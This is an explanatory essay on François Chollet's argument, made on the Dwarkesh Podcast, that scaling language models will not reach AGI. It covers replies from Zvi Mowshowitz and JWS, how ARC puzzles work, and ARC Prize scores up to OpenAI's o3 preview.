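# Zvi Mowshowitz on François Chollet's case that scaling language models will not reach AGI

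## Chollet's argument and the points it turns on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. Scaling means improving such models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. AI researchers disagree about whether scaling leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because they define AGI differently. Many mean a system that can do most human work, but François Chollet means one that can quickly master any new skill from little data. He does not think that scaling LLMs will produce such a system.

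Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the creator of Keras, a software library for building neural networks, made his case on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 11 June 2024, in the episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued the other side for most of an hour and a half. Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, but he took seriously the possibility that scaling would work. Six months earlier, in *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) had written that if scaling kept working, there was reason to expect AIs able to automate most cognitive labor by 2040 or much sooner, and that otherwise the path to AGI looked much longer.

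Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, joined for the last half hour. He and Chollet were launching the ARC Prize that day, with a pool of just over $1 million. They offered $500,000 to the first team to score 85% on puzzles Chollet had designed, and another $100,000 that year for the top scores and the best paper. Winners had to publish their solutions. Entries had to run offline on modest hardware, which kept the largest commercial models out of the main contest.

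JWS (2024) went through the conversation claim by claim in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly took Chollet's side. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) disagreed with many of Chollet's claims in "The ARC of Progress", a section of his newsletter issue *AI #69*.

### How an ARC puzzle works

ARC stands for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, an input and an output, and a single hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver works out the rule from the pairs and applies it to a new input. A cell holds one of ten symbols, which people usually see as colors and a language model usually receives as digits. Here is a made-up example, kept very small:

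```
             input        output

pair 1       3 0 0        0 0 3
             3 3 0        0 3 3
             0 0 5        5 0 0

pair 2       0 7 7        7 7 0
             0 0 7        7 0 0
             2 0 0        0 0 2

test         4 0 0          ?
             0 4 0
             4 4 6
```

The rule is to flip the grid left to right, so the answer has the rows 0 0 4, then 0 4 0, then 6 4 4. In the programming language Python the whole rule fits on one line:

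```
output = [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

An answer scores 1 if every cell is right and 0 otherwise, so a near miss earns nothing.

Solving ARC puzzles requires what Chollet calls core knowledge (objects, counting, simple geometry, symmetry, things bouncing off walls) and nothing taught in school. He thinks children have this knowledge by the age of four. He said that smart adults score 90 to 95% on ARC and that average people scored about 85% when his side tested them. Patel was not convinced by the 85% figure, because the people tested were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and he doubted that they resembled the median human.

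The other design rule is that every puzzle should be new, so that no one can answer from memory. Chollet admitted that ARC falls short of this, because some puzzles repeat one another and some may resemble material online. He also said that a team could generate millions of ARC-like puzzles, train on them and score well simply because they overlap with the test.

Patel fairly objected that an LLM gets the grid as a string of digits, and that a person working from that string would struggle too. Chollet answered that the grids are small and easy to write out as sequences, and that a model trained further on some of the puzzles does fine on slight variations of them. He concludes that the model can read the grid and learn the rule, and that it fails on new puzzles only because they are unfamiliar. This is decent evidence, but results from a model with extra training on grids are a weaker guide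 to how well an ordinary model recognizes patterns in them.

### From stored programs to ARC

People who expect scaling to work point to scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computing power used in training and the resulting performance. Chollet's objection starts with how performance is measured, which in practice is by benchmark scores.

Patel read out a problem from one of them, GSM8K, a set of school math questions on which he said models were scoring 95%. A class has 30 students; a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought that solving it took reasoning, because the solver has to handle fractions and combine several steps. Chollet called GSM8K a memorization benchmark, because a model that has stored the template "take these fractions of the total and subtract them" only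 has to put in the new numbers.

Chollet was willing to let people call applying a stored template reasoning, but he distinguished it from program synthesis, in which no stored template fits and the solver has to build a new procedure from pieces of old ones. His "memorization" is therefore much broader than the everyday word, since it covers storing methods as well as facts. In this sense, a student who has learned long division and applies it to new numbers is memorizing.

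In Chollet's argument, a larger model with more training data stores more templates, so its scores rise on any benchmark that can be solved with templates. He agreed that such a model becomes more useful and more widely applicable. He calls this skill, and he said that it adds nothing to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to approach any problem and master it quickly from very little data. "General intelligence is not task-specific skill scaled up to many skills," he said, because the space of possible skills is infinite and training on millions of tasks covers almost none of it.

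The space of possible situations is infinite, and Chollet argues that covering only the part that comes up would not be enough, because that part keeps changing. Many insects get by on behavior that evolution encoded in their genes, and he thinks humans would have done the same if their surroundings had been static enough. He compared intelligence to finding a path across the map in a strategy game, where some areas are hidden and others have changed since the player last looked. If the map were complete and fixed, a player could memorize every route and would not need to work any out.

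Chollet's evidence is ARC, whose puzzles need little knowledge and can be solved by short programs, like the one-line flip above. He argued that LLMs should solve ARC if they could write even simple new programs for themselves. In June 2024 they did badly at it, despite having far more knowledge than any child. He also cited the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter along the alphabet, which he said models could manage only for the shifts common on the internet.

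Chollet argues by elimination. He rules out complexity, lack of knowledge and trouble reading the grids as reasons language models do poorly on ARC, and concludes that they lack the ability to synthesize programs. The argument depends on that list of alternatives being complete. Mowshowitz suggests another explanation, that ARC may simply test what humans happen to pick up without trying.

Chollet conceded that reasoning needs memory to work from, that most of what people learn in school is memorization, and that humans never do pure pattern matching or pure reasoning. Someone proving a theorem searches for a proof, for example, but memories of other proofs guide the search. He had been saying for years that scaling deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would keep bringing benefits. He also said that memorization could automate almost anything that does not change. When Patel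 asked whether most jobs are like that, he said that "potentially" there was a lot to automate, although he expected there to be more software engineers in five years. His claim is about how models handle situations their training did not cover, so neither a commercially successful LLM nor widespread automation would refute it.

### Interpolation and generalization

JWS sorted the conversation by theme, which brought out four cruxes, or points of disagreement that would change someone's conclusion if settled. JWS was openly sceptical of short timelines to AGI when giving the essay's verdicts, and told readers not to defer to the essay.

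The point that took up most of the conversation concerns interpolation, which means filling in between examples already seen. Chollet describes an LLM as a very large curve fitted to its training data, and says it answers by reading off points on that curve. Patel countered that enough interpolation might simply be generalization, and he offered two pieces of evidence.

One point was grokking, an effect researchers sometimes see in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, switches rather abruptly to a solution that also works on examples it has never seen. Patel mentioned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock there are 144 possible sums, and a network can store them as a table or find the rule. Chollet recognized the effect and explained it by the minimum description length principle, the idea that the shortest program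 that fits the data will generalize best. A rule is shorter than a table, so pressure to compress pushes the network from the table to the rule. He called this memorization plus regularization, where regularization is pressure towards simpler solutions. Patel asked whether this was just generalization, and Chollet said that it did lead to generalization.

Patel then built on that concession. He argued that one program serving many skills takes less room than a separate program for each, so training should keep pushing models towards more general programs and eventually general intelligence. Chollet agreed that LLMs have a fixed number of parameters, have to compress, and reuse pieces of old programs for new ones. But he did not accept that this leads to general intelligence, because a curve fitted in this way needs many examples close to any point where it has to work, and so it can only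 generalize locally.

The other piece of evidence was that Google's Gemini 1.5 model could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after Google put a grammar book and a dictionary of it into the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the model gets better at a task from material in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Patel said that he could not have done as much with Spanish from a dictionary. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. He said that if Patel were right, LLMs would do very well on ARC.

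JWS judged that Chollet won the argument on this crux, partly because he knows the models better and partly because Patel kept repeating that enough interpolation is generalization, which assumes the point in dispute. On Kalamang, JWS was unsure who won and found it very odd that a model could handle the language but not solve ARC. JWS seems right that Patel assumed the answer, but so did Chollet. Chollet inferred from his theory that the training data contained a Kalamang template, without looking for one, and he could explain almost any success the same way. Neither he nor Patel could see inside the model.

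In a related disagreement in the comments, JWS argued that an LLM learns nothing after training, because a prompt doesn't change its weights. One commenter replied that a prompt does change the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes the text. The commenter argued that if this doesn't count as learning, then neither does what a person picks up and holds for less than a minute. JWS was not persuaded, but took the reply as a reason to read more.

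### Output and process

Patel was most annoyed by the word "memorization". He said that nobody describes a child who has learned algebra and can solve any problem in it as having memorized algebra, and asked why people say this of a model that does the same. Chollet replied that the child and the model sometimes are doing the same thing, since a child who learns to add is storing a procedure that other people worked out.

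Patel also asked whether it would still be memorization if a company trained a model on recordings of what every remote worker does on screen, and the model replaced them all and generated trillions of dollars of economic activity. Chollet said it could be. In his view, automation is not the same as intelligence, and people need intelligence as soon as they have to deal with change, novelty or uncertainty.

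JWS thought that Patel judges intelligence by its outputs while Chollet judges it by the process behind them, and that the term AGI makes the confusion worse. JWS accepted that AI could transform the economy without ever being general in Chollet's sense, and thought this more likely to cause economic disruption than catastrophe. But JWS sympathized with Chollet here too, and the essay describes Patel's picture of general intelligence as a patchwork of local abilities as impoverished.

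Some of this is only a choice of definition, which no experiment will settle. The essay's more useful observation is that Chollet's deepest claim is about the world more than about LLMs. He thinks life contains so much irreducible change that no stock of stored programs will get anyone through it. JWS suspects that without this belief, Chollet would be much closer to the people who expect scaling to work. This belief is open to evidence, and Mowshowitz disputes it directly, since he thinks pattern matching could handle everything in most human days.

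### The pieces missing beyond scale

Hardly anyone in the conversation believed that scale alone would be enough to reach AGI. Patel reported that even his most optimistic friends expected to add something for slow, deliberate thinking, often called System 2. They would give models more computation when they answer, and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. They thought this would be fairly straightforward because pre-training had already given the models a rich set of concepts to reason with.

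Chollet held the opposite view, that memory is the easy part and the architecture of reasoning is hard and unobvious. He favored program search, in which a computer tries combinations of basic operations until one reproduces all the examples. For the puzzle above, it might try rotating the grid, then recoloring it, then flipping it, and find that the flip fits both pairs. Two examples are enough for this method, but the number of possible programs grows quickly. With 100 basic operations there are 100 million possible four-step programs, and real searches on ARC used libraries of 100 to 200 operations. Training a neural network, by contrast, uses computation efficiently but needs a great many examples. Chollet wanted to combine the two by having a neural network suggest which step the search program should try next, much as a chess player's intuition picks out a few moves worth calculating.

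JWS sided with Chollet again, saying that the optimists seemed to have assumed common-sense reasoning would be the easy part. But the essay offers little evidence for the opposite assumption beyond citing writers who share it, such as the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Chollet said that whether the additions would be easy was an empirical question.

The disagreement may also be hard to settle. Patel asked whether an LLM that writes and runs Python code to solve a puzzle is already doing program synthesis, and Chollet thought that adding a code interpreter was perfectly legitimate. JWS argued in the comments that once people build enough around a model, the result is no longer well described as an LLM. If such a system succeeds, optimists can credit the LLM at its center, while sceptics can point out that it needed something more. Patel seems to have become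 less relaxed about the missing pieces over the following year. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning as it works, "a huge bottleneck", which is close to Chollet's complaint that a finished model is frozen.

### What would change Chollet's mind

Patel asked early on what a future model would have to do to convince Chollet. Chollet said he would need to see a "critical mass of cases" in which a model given a task that is "truly novel from the perspective of its training data" can "actually adapt on the fly". He would apply the same test to any AI technique, and would also want the system to pick up new skills efficiently.

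The wording is fairly demanding. One striking success is not enough, and a task that seems new to the people watching may already be familiar to the model. The model must also learn quickly, so one that succeeds only after millions of practice examples does not qualify.

Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC within a year would put the field on track for AGI. Chollet said "quite possibly, yes", provided nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. He said of the brute-force approach, "With enough scale, you can always cheat." He thought even a solution that avoided this would probably not be AGI itself, but he would regard it as a huge milestone.

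Patel questioned the proviso. Scores on other benchmarks designed to test general ability, such as MMLU and MATH, had risen from very low to nearly perfect within a few years, and he saw no reason why ARC should be different. He also asked what good intelligence is if a model trained on enough material can beat every test that supposedly requires it.

JWS read this exchange through Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who described how researchers protect a core theory by giving up the secondary assumptions around it. On this reading, when LLMs do well on MMLU and terribly on ARC, the assumption to give up is that the usual benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, and the core claim that LLMs will not scale to AGI stands. JWS endorsed this move and promised a change of opinion if someone beat ARC within the prize's rules, though the direction of the change would depend on how they did it.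 The description is candid, but it also shows how a sceptic could accommodate contrary evidence for a long time without giving up the core claim, so it matters a lot that Chollet said in advance what evidence would count.

Chollet's test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what was in the training data. Patel remarked that models have now been trained on so much data that people have trouble telling whether a given example is new to a model. Knoop complained that the technical reports on GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading models from OpenAI and Google, had left out the technical detail. Chollet advised writing new puzzles that are obvious to people and as original as possible, and keeping them private.

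## Mowshowitz's reply from everyday experience

Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, and he worries that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *AI #68*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 14 June, Mowshowitz (2024) only noted that the Chollet interview was out and promised to cover it the following week. He did so in "The ARC of Progress", a section of *AI #69*. It reads like notes taken while listening, many with timestamps, so the arguments are short and he does not join them into a single case.

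### What Mowshowitz grants

Mowshowitz disagreed with Chollet's claims but was delighted by the prize, and he thanked the organizers for putting money behind their view. He also quoted Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, who called this the correct way to be sceptical of LLMs: naming something they can't do but should be able to do if they were generally intelligent, then seeing whether later systems get closer.

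Mowshowitz accepts part of the theory too. He thinks there is a "raw G" that more memorization can't increase. Psychologists use g for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He likes the point that people's potential intelligence is mostly genetic. He adds that no amount of training data would turn most people into Einstein, though too little could make Einstein effectively stupider. He thinks a model's architecture and training method similarly cap how intelligent it can get "in some sense".

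From here, Chollet needs only the further claim that the cap for LLMs lies below human intelligence. Mowshowitz doesn't say where he thinks the cap lies. He is optimistic about the models mostly because of their track record. He says people keep announcing that AI won't do something any time soon and offering a prize, and then somebody gets an AI to do it. He cites a new ARC result by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the odds on a prediction market.

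But Mowshowitz also repeated a point from the podcast that makes this kind of record less impressive. Researchers only use a benchmark once models can get a reasonable score on it, so unsurprisingly the most used ones keep getting saturated. That also weakens Patel's argument that ARC would be saturated as quickly as other benchmarks, since models could already do reasonably well on those when they became popular.

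### Puzzles and familiar patterns

Mowshowitz tried some of the sample puzzles and solved them instantly. He thought his method was closer to memorization than Chollet wants to admit. He ran through familiar patterns, such as symmetry, frequency, enclosure and finding a path, until one fitted. He compared this to math competitions, where contestants use their intelligence but largely learn patterns and then match them. One puzzle he showed his readers had some clever misdirection, but the answer came down to roughly one word, and he said it would be in his "top 100 things to check".

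He concludes that ARC is easy for people because it tests things people pick up without trying. It suits "exactly human-shaped things", and it doesn't use language, which is what LLMs handle best.

His evidence for the first part is how solving the puzzles felt, which is weak evidence of how he solved them. Someone who sees an answer at once can't tell whether their brain recalled a stored pattern or ran a fast search without their noticing. The one-word answer doesn't show which happened either, because people can often name a rule in a word once they have found it. The solver also still has to work out whether "symmetry" means flipping the grid left to right, flipping it top to bottom, or completing a half-finished shape.

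Chollet could also accept most of the description, since he told Patel that people build new programs from pieces of old ones. He and Mowshowitz agree that people bring a stock of pieces to the puzzle, but disagree about whether a typical puzzle needs one piece from the stock or a new combination. With a stock of 100 patterns, a person might quickly check each one, but there are 10,000 ways to apply one pattern and then another, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

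Mowshowitz guessed that if he tried every such pattern he had and none worked, his score on the remaining puzzles "would not be all that great". Chollet should expect people to do fairly well on those puzzles, because that is where they would have to build something new. To help decide between these views, an experimenter could sort the puzzles by whether one common pattern solves them and compare people's scores on the two groups. Mowshowitz only offered the guess, which he based on a handful of samples.

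The second part of his objection is stronger. Chollet limited ARC to core knowledge, which he said LLMs "for sure" have. But a model might be able to explain symmetry and still not notice it in a grid of digits, much as a beginner at chess can explain a fork and still miss one on the board. If so, a low ARC score might reflect missing habits of perception rather than the inability to build new programs that Chollet infers from it.

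Mowshowitz suggested giving an LLM the habits directly. He would describe the common patterns, ask the LLM which might apply, and have it check them against the examples. He assumed Chollet would call this cheating, and replied that by those principles "humans are almost always cheating on everything".

### How much of a day is new

Chollet had already granted much of this. When Patel said that people rely on stored patterns too, Chollet answered that they do so "all the time" but are not limited to it. He also agreed that chess at the highest level is all about memorization. His main point is that people can also adapt when they have no stored pattern to use, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that this was Chollet's answer. So the objection about cheating doesn't refute Chollet, and the remaining dispute is about how often people need to adapt in this way.

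Patel asked Chollet when, during a day at work, a Google programmer would do something that could not come from a stored template. Chollet told him to forget about programmers, because for every human, every day "is full of novel things that they've not been prepared for". He said nobody could get through life on memorization alone.

Mowshowitz was very confident that this is "hugely false, not merely technically false". He thinks a person can get through a day without meeting anything of the sort, and that most days are like this, if pattern matching counts as memorization.

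When Patel pressed for an example, Chollet offered the interview itself, since Patel had never been in that room, had perhaps been in the city a few times, and had never interviewed Chollet. Mowshowitz called the example extremely narrow and otherwise wrong, without explaining why. One possible reason is that Patel interviews people for a living, so a new guest in a new room resembles the new numbers in GSM8K problems, and Chollet attributed models' success on those problems to memorization. If unfamiliar details make the interview novel for Patel, new numbers should also make a math problem novel for a model.

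Chollet's other example was better because it compared a person and a machine facing the same change. He said that a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left, and could not even cope with New York without more training. A visiting Californian can drive in London on the first day, though nervously. Patel replied that self-driving cars aren't AGI, and Chollet answered that they use the same architecture as LLMs. That connects them only weakly, because two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in size and training.

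Mowshowitz also cited a reader poll on the question, though he admitted that it was confounded because its wording contained a negation that some people read backwards. He thought the poll still supported his point, since on either reading about half of the respondents were above 50% and half below, while Chollet's figure was 100%.

The conclusion drawn from the poll doesn't hold, because misreading pushes a poll towards an even split. If 90% of respondents agreed with Chollet and 40% of each side read the question backwards, 54% would give Chollet's answer on purpose and another 4% by accident. The total would be 58%, so overwhelming agreement would look like a near tie. Even a clear question would have measured only what people believe about their own days, and they may not be able to tell when they are doing something new.

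Still, Mowshowitz is probably right about most days. Commuting, cooking, answering email and sitting in meetings are familiar kinds of activity, even when the details are new. Chollet overstated his case by saying that every day is full of situations people haven't prepared for.

But Mowshowitz's "most days" reply addresses only the first of Chollet's two claims. The second was that nobody can live on memorization alone, and a few exceptional days are enough to make that true. If 99% of someone's days are routine, three or four a year are not, and those may well include the day the business fails or a parent falls ill. People also had to think hard in the first month of a job they now do without thought. Mowshowitz came close to saying this himself. He liked Chollet's line that intelligence is what people use when they don't know what to do, and asked whether people also use it to work out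 what to do so that they won't need it later. If they do, counting the days on which people need intelligence understates how much they depend on it.

His point matters more for employment. A system that could handle only routine days could still do a lot of paid work if employers kept a few people on for the exceptions, as long as someone noticed them in time.

### How wide is "memorization"?

Mowshowitz attached a condition to his claim about human days, that pattern matching counts as memorization, and he said of that question, "I can see it both ways." Much of the argument depends on the answer. There are at least three ways to draw the line:

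| What counts as memorization | A school math problem with new numbers | An ordinary day | A new ARC puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored answers | No | No | No |
| Also reusing a stored method on new details | Yes | Mostly | Only if a single stored rule fits |
| Also combining stored methods in new ways | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes |

If memorization is defined as narrowly as possible, Chollet is right that nobody lives by it, but LLMs aren't confined to it either, since they solve math problems with numbers they have never seen. In the comments on *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, JWS gave the extreme case of a lookup table holding all the answers to ARC. It would score 100%, but JWS did not think it would involve any learning.

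The widest definition of memorization helps Mowshowitz's argument, because it counts nearly all of human life as memorization. But it also covers what Chollet calls program synthesis, so "LLMs only memorize" would no longer be a criticism.

Chollet mostly uses the middle definition, the only one of the three that makes the disagreement about facts. Under this definition, Mowshowitz's claim about ordinary days is plausible, and Chollet is claiming that LLMs can reuse methods but can't combine them into new ones, or can do so only very poorly. How people spend their days isn't evidence about whether LLMs can combine methods.

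JWS dislikes the idea that people are "mere pattern matchers" and finds it rather misanthropic. The essay's example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who heard from a machine learning researcher that the early language model GPT-2 was just a brute-force statistical pattern matcher. Alexander was tempted to reply that the researcher's mother was one too, which he thought was true. JWS thinks the researcher may have been right about GPT-2. Mowshowitz's claim is milder than Alexander's, since he says only that pattern matching would be enough for most days and believes there is a raw ability beyond it. His claim could also be correct even if it is unflattering to people.

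### The No True Scotsman charge

Mowshowitz's last objection is that Chollet's standard for intelligence is "in large part" a No True Scotsman. In the story behind the name, a man says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing, hears of one who did, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would, protecting his claim by changing what the word means. Mowshowitz did not think this was all Chollet was doing, because Chollet was also pointing to a raw ability that memorizing can't raise. But he noted that "No one can tackle literally any problem". Anyone looking for a problem that people can't solve would find one, and it might even seem simple.

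He gave no example, but it is easy to make one up. Read a three-by-three grid as a nine-digit number, multiply it by 7, and write the last nine digits of the result back into the grid:

```
input        output

3 8 1        6 6 9
4 0 6        8 4 4
2 9 5        0 6 5
```

The program is very short and uses only school arithmetic, yet few people would find the rule from two or three such pairs. Chollet could fairly reply that the example breaks ARC's rules, which exclude anything learned in school. But then the "any problem" in his definition of general intelligence would cover only problems that suit the knowledge people start with. Taken literally, the definition fits no human, so he has to mean something like "as adaptable as a person". An LLM might be less adaptable than a person and still have some of the same ability. Patel kept suggesting this when he talked about a spectrum, and at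 one point Chollet agreed that LLMs cover the earliest part of it.

The charge is only partly fair as a description of how Chollet argued, though. The man in the story changes his definition after hearing the counterexample, whereas Chollet published his definition and his puzzles in 2019, before the models in question existed, and put up money for anyone who could beat the puzzles. The charge fits much better when he explains away successes, as he did with the Kalamang translations.

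### What would follow if Chollet were right

JWS was disappointed by the reaction to Greenblatt's result. Some people treated it as settling the debate over ARC, and JWS wrote that Mowshowitz also "seems to dismiss" ARC, even though he praised Chollet for making a stand with a benchmark. JWS thinks the importance of AI safety depends heavily on whether models can reason robustly about things unlike their training data, since a system that can't may not be capable of anything new or dangerous.

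"Dismiss" is a bit strong, since Mowshowitz went through the interview point by point. But JWS has noticed a real gap, because an argument about ordinary days is little evidence of how a model behaves in extraordinary ones. Chollet's view doesn't entirely reassure JWS either. In the comments, JWS wrote that perhaps their greatest fear about handing power to complex AI systems is that a combination of them might replace everything people are needed for, even if no single part is intelligent.

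Chollet and Knoop said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years because it ended the open sharing of research and got everyone to focus on LLMs, which they see as an "off ramp" on the road to AGI. Mowshowitz disagreed, and found it weird to think that progress was not being made. But he wrote that he was "hopeful they are right", since a long delay would be good news for someone with his worries.

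JWS argues in the essay that if Chollet is right, that is strong evidence that AI safety work is not overwhelmingly valuable. Researchers would know very little about what general AI will look like, so they would have little idea how to make it safe. JWS also argues that people who expected scaling to work should lose influence, and that effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers where they will do the most good, should reconsider how much they give to AI safety.

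Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also expects LLMs to plateau, rejected this in the comments with an allegory. In it, very capable aliens are almost certain to reach Earth eventually, but nobody knows when they will come or whether they will care about human welfare. A scientist called Dr. S spots dots in the sky, says they may be the aliens, and predicts that they will arrive in five to ten years. Everyone becomes interested in preparing, but the dots turn out to be small meteors. The aliens stand for AGI, the dots for LLMs, and Dr. S for anyone who says that LLMs will scale to AGI without new ideas. Byrnes argues that the mistake about the dots only puts people back where they were, with the aliens still almost certain to come.

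He also argued that there would still be useful work to do. Researchers already know something about the algorithm the human brain runs to invent things and get things done, so they can plan for an AGI that works in a similar way. Better institutions for cooperation between companies and governments would help with any kind of AGI. Byrnes did share one of JWS's complaints, that many people in AI safety confidently guess from today's LLMs how much computing power the first AGI will need and which company will build it.

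JWS answered that the allegory's first line assumes too much, since nobody knows the aliens are coming and there is no sign of them in the sky. If Dr. S were right, preparing for them would be a priority. But having looked through the telescope and seen meteors, JWS would be upset to find people still raising money for an anti-alien laser when they could be buying bednets against malaria. JWS also suspects that a real digital being would be very different from the single-minded optimizers that safety researchers worry about, but called this highly speculative and would not bet humanity's future on it.

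Some made-up numbers illustrate their disagreement. Suppose someone gives LLMs a 50% chance of scaling to AGI and, if they don't, a 90% chance that AGI arrives by another route within 50 years. The total chance of AGI is 95%, and learning that LLMs will plateau lowers it only to 90%. The work becomes less urgent but is still needed. If the chance by another route is 10%, the same news cuts the total from 55% to 10%. Byrnes's conclusion follows from the first set of numbers and JWS's from the second, so Chollet's claim about LLMs doesn't settle which of them is right.

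Another commenter asked whether this was the crux, and whether JWS put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 10%. JWS declined to give a number, saying they were too uncertain to know whether a probability would make sense, and that most of the arguments they had seen relied on other people's guesses or extended straight lines on graphs. That answer is honest, but it gives little support for moving money away from safety work, since that choice depends on roughly how likely AGI is. Chollet's own estimate doesn't help JWS much either, since he expected AGI between 2038 and 2048, according to a comment in the same thread.

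## What the puzzle tests have shown

ARC scores are more direct evidence about Chollet's claim than anyone's impression of an ordinary day, but they come from several sets of puzzles that differ in difficulty and secrecy. Anyone can download the public training puzzles and the harder public test puzzles, along with their answers. The private test set stays on Kaggle, the website that hosts the prize contest, and only offline programs can attempt it. In mid-2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set for testing commercial models. It doesn't publish those puzzles, but the companies running the models receive them during the test.

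A system's score on one set of puzzles is a poor predictor of its score on another. Systems usually did worse on the private puzzles, which Chollet wrote last and considered more varied than the public ones.

### Fine-tuning on the puzzle itself

When Chollet and Patel spoke, Jack Cole's team held the record on the private set with 34%, and Patel cited it as a sign that LLMs could do ARC. The team had trained an LLM on millions of computer-generated ARC-style puzzles. It then added test-time fine-tuning, adjusting the model's weights on a puzzle's examples just before the model answers it. With three example pairs, for instance, a program can hide one output, train the model to predict it from the other two pairs, and repeat with a different output hidden.

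Chollet credited the fine-tuning, which let the system learn from the puzzle it was solving. He saw this as a way to get an LLM to do program synthesis. JWS agreed that it was a different approach from making LLMs larger.

But the millions of practice puzzles are the kind of preparation Chollet had warned about. The 34% score doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of adapting to each puzzle. The same system scored about 52% on the public test set, so some of its skill seems to have been specific to puzzles its makers could see.

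### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried a different approach in the week of the podcast, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024). He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write programs and did not change its weights. He gave it each puzzle as a picture and in several text forms, including lists of the cells that changed between input and output. His prompts also contained handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning about a puzzle.

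GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, and Greenblatt ran each one on the example pairs. He then took the 12 most promising failures, showed GPT-4o their output, and asked it to fix the code, which gave roughly 3,000 more programs. He submitted the three most common answers from the programs that got every example right.

Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles. Mowshowitz quoted 51%, the figure from before Greenblatt fixed a bug. The method scored 72% on the easier training puzzles, where the Mechanical Turk workers scored 85%. Nobody had measured how well people do on the public test set, but Greenblatt guessed that typical workers would score about 70%.

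In *AI #69*, Mowshowitz noted that the method was ineligible for the prize, "but still, that escalated quickly". Greenblatt first presented his result as a new record, comparing his public score with Cole's private one. Greenblatt corrected the post after commenters pointed out that Cole's system did about as well on the public puzzles. He later took first place on the semi-private leaderboard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives his score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

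Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the score. At that rate, going from 50% to 85% would take nearly 12 doublings, or about 3,250 times as many programs (about 26 million per puzzle). This is an extrapolation, and Greenblatt expected the trend to break down in fewer than ten doublings. ARC Prize estimated that beating ARC this way would take over 100 million programs.

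ARC Prize also pointed out that brute-force search, with no AI, can solve at least half of ARC. So 50% is not very impressive in itself, but GPT-4o's use of so few programs to get there is more interesting. With 100 basic operations to choose from, 8,000 random four-step programs would cover less than 0.01% of the possibilities. GPT-4o was clearly using the examples to guess programs roughly similar to the correct one.

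### Credit for the model or the scaffold

In the comments on *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, JWS praised the work but thought the intelligence in it was Greenblatt's. Greenblatt had built the scaffold (the prompts and code around the model), chosen how to represent the grids, written the reasoning examples and added the debugging step.

Greenblatt's own measurements partly support JWS. He estimated that with his first prompt and no debugging, GPT-4o would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%, nearly 190 times as many as he used. GPT-4o got 5% on the semi-private set when ARC Prize asked it directly for the answers.

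Greenblatt replied that far more skilled work had gone into GPT-4o than into his scaffold, which took six days, and that the much weaker GPT-2 or GPT-3 would score almost nothing in the same scaffold. He also imagined a sceptic who says that humans didn't really reach the moon, because it took humans plus organizations plus science. JWS answered that an LLM alone is easy to scale, but a system containing one is not, and suspected that tuning a scaffold for ARC would make it worse at everything else.

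Both score gaps are real, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. JWS and Greenblatt did agree on a more useful experiment, which was to run one general scaffold on many different tests. Abilities that depend on code written for ARC would then not show up in the scores on the other tests.

Greenblatt also drew a conclusion about in-context learning. He listed three claims and argued that they can't all be true:

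- Scoring 50% on the public test puzzles takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Choosing among some 6,000 candidate programs doesn't count as learning.
- LLMs never learn while they are running.

He rejected the last claim. He thought GPT-4o did learn from a prompt, though much less competently than people do. JWS kept the claim because the model's weights stay fixed, but admitted that rejecting either of the other two felt unsatisfying.

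The examples in the prompt improved GPT-4o's guesses, and that is what matters for its abilities, whatever people call it. Chollet can accept this without much difficulty. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet as saying that generating programs and running them to see which work is program synthesis, with the LLM supplying the intuition about where to look. This is the hybrid he had recommended to Patel. Someone else objected that if adding a Python interpreter is enough to make a hybrid, the claim that AI needs hybrids isn't very interesting. The commenter answered that an LLM could still prove the claim wrong by reading the puzzles and writing out the solutions directly.

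### The o3 preview

OpenAI came close to that six months later. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computing power. The higher score passed the 80% that Patel had asked Chollet about in June.

The main scores on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, were:

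| System | Public test | Semi-private test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 9% | 5% | – |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model | 21.2% | 18% | – |
| Cole's team, June 2024 | about 52% | – | 34% |
| Greenblatt's method with GPT-4o | 50% | 43% | – |
| Best entry in the 2024 prize contest | – | – | 55.5% |
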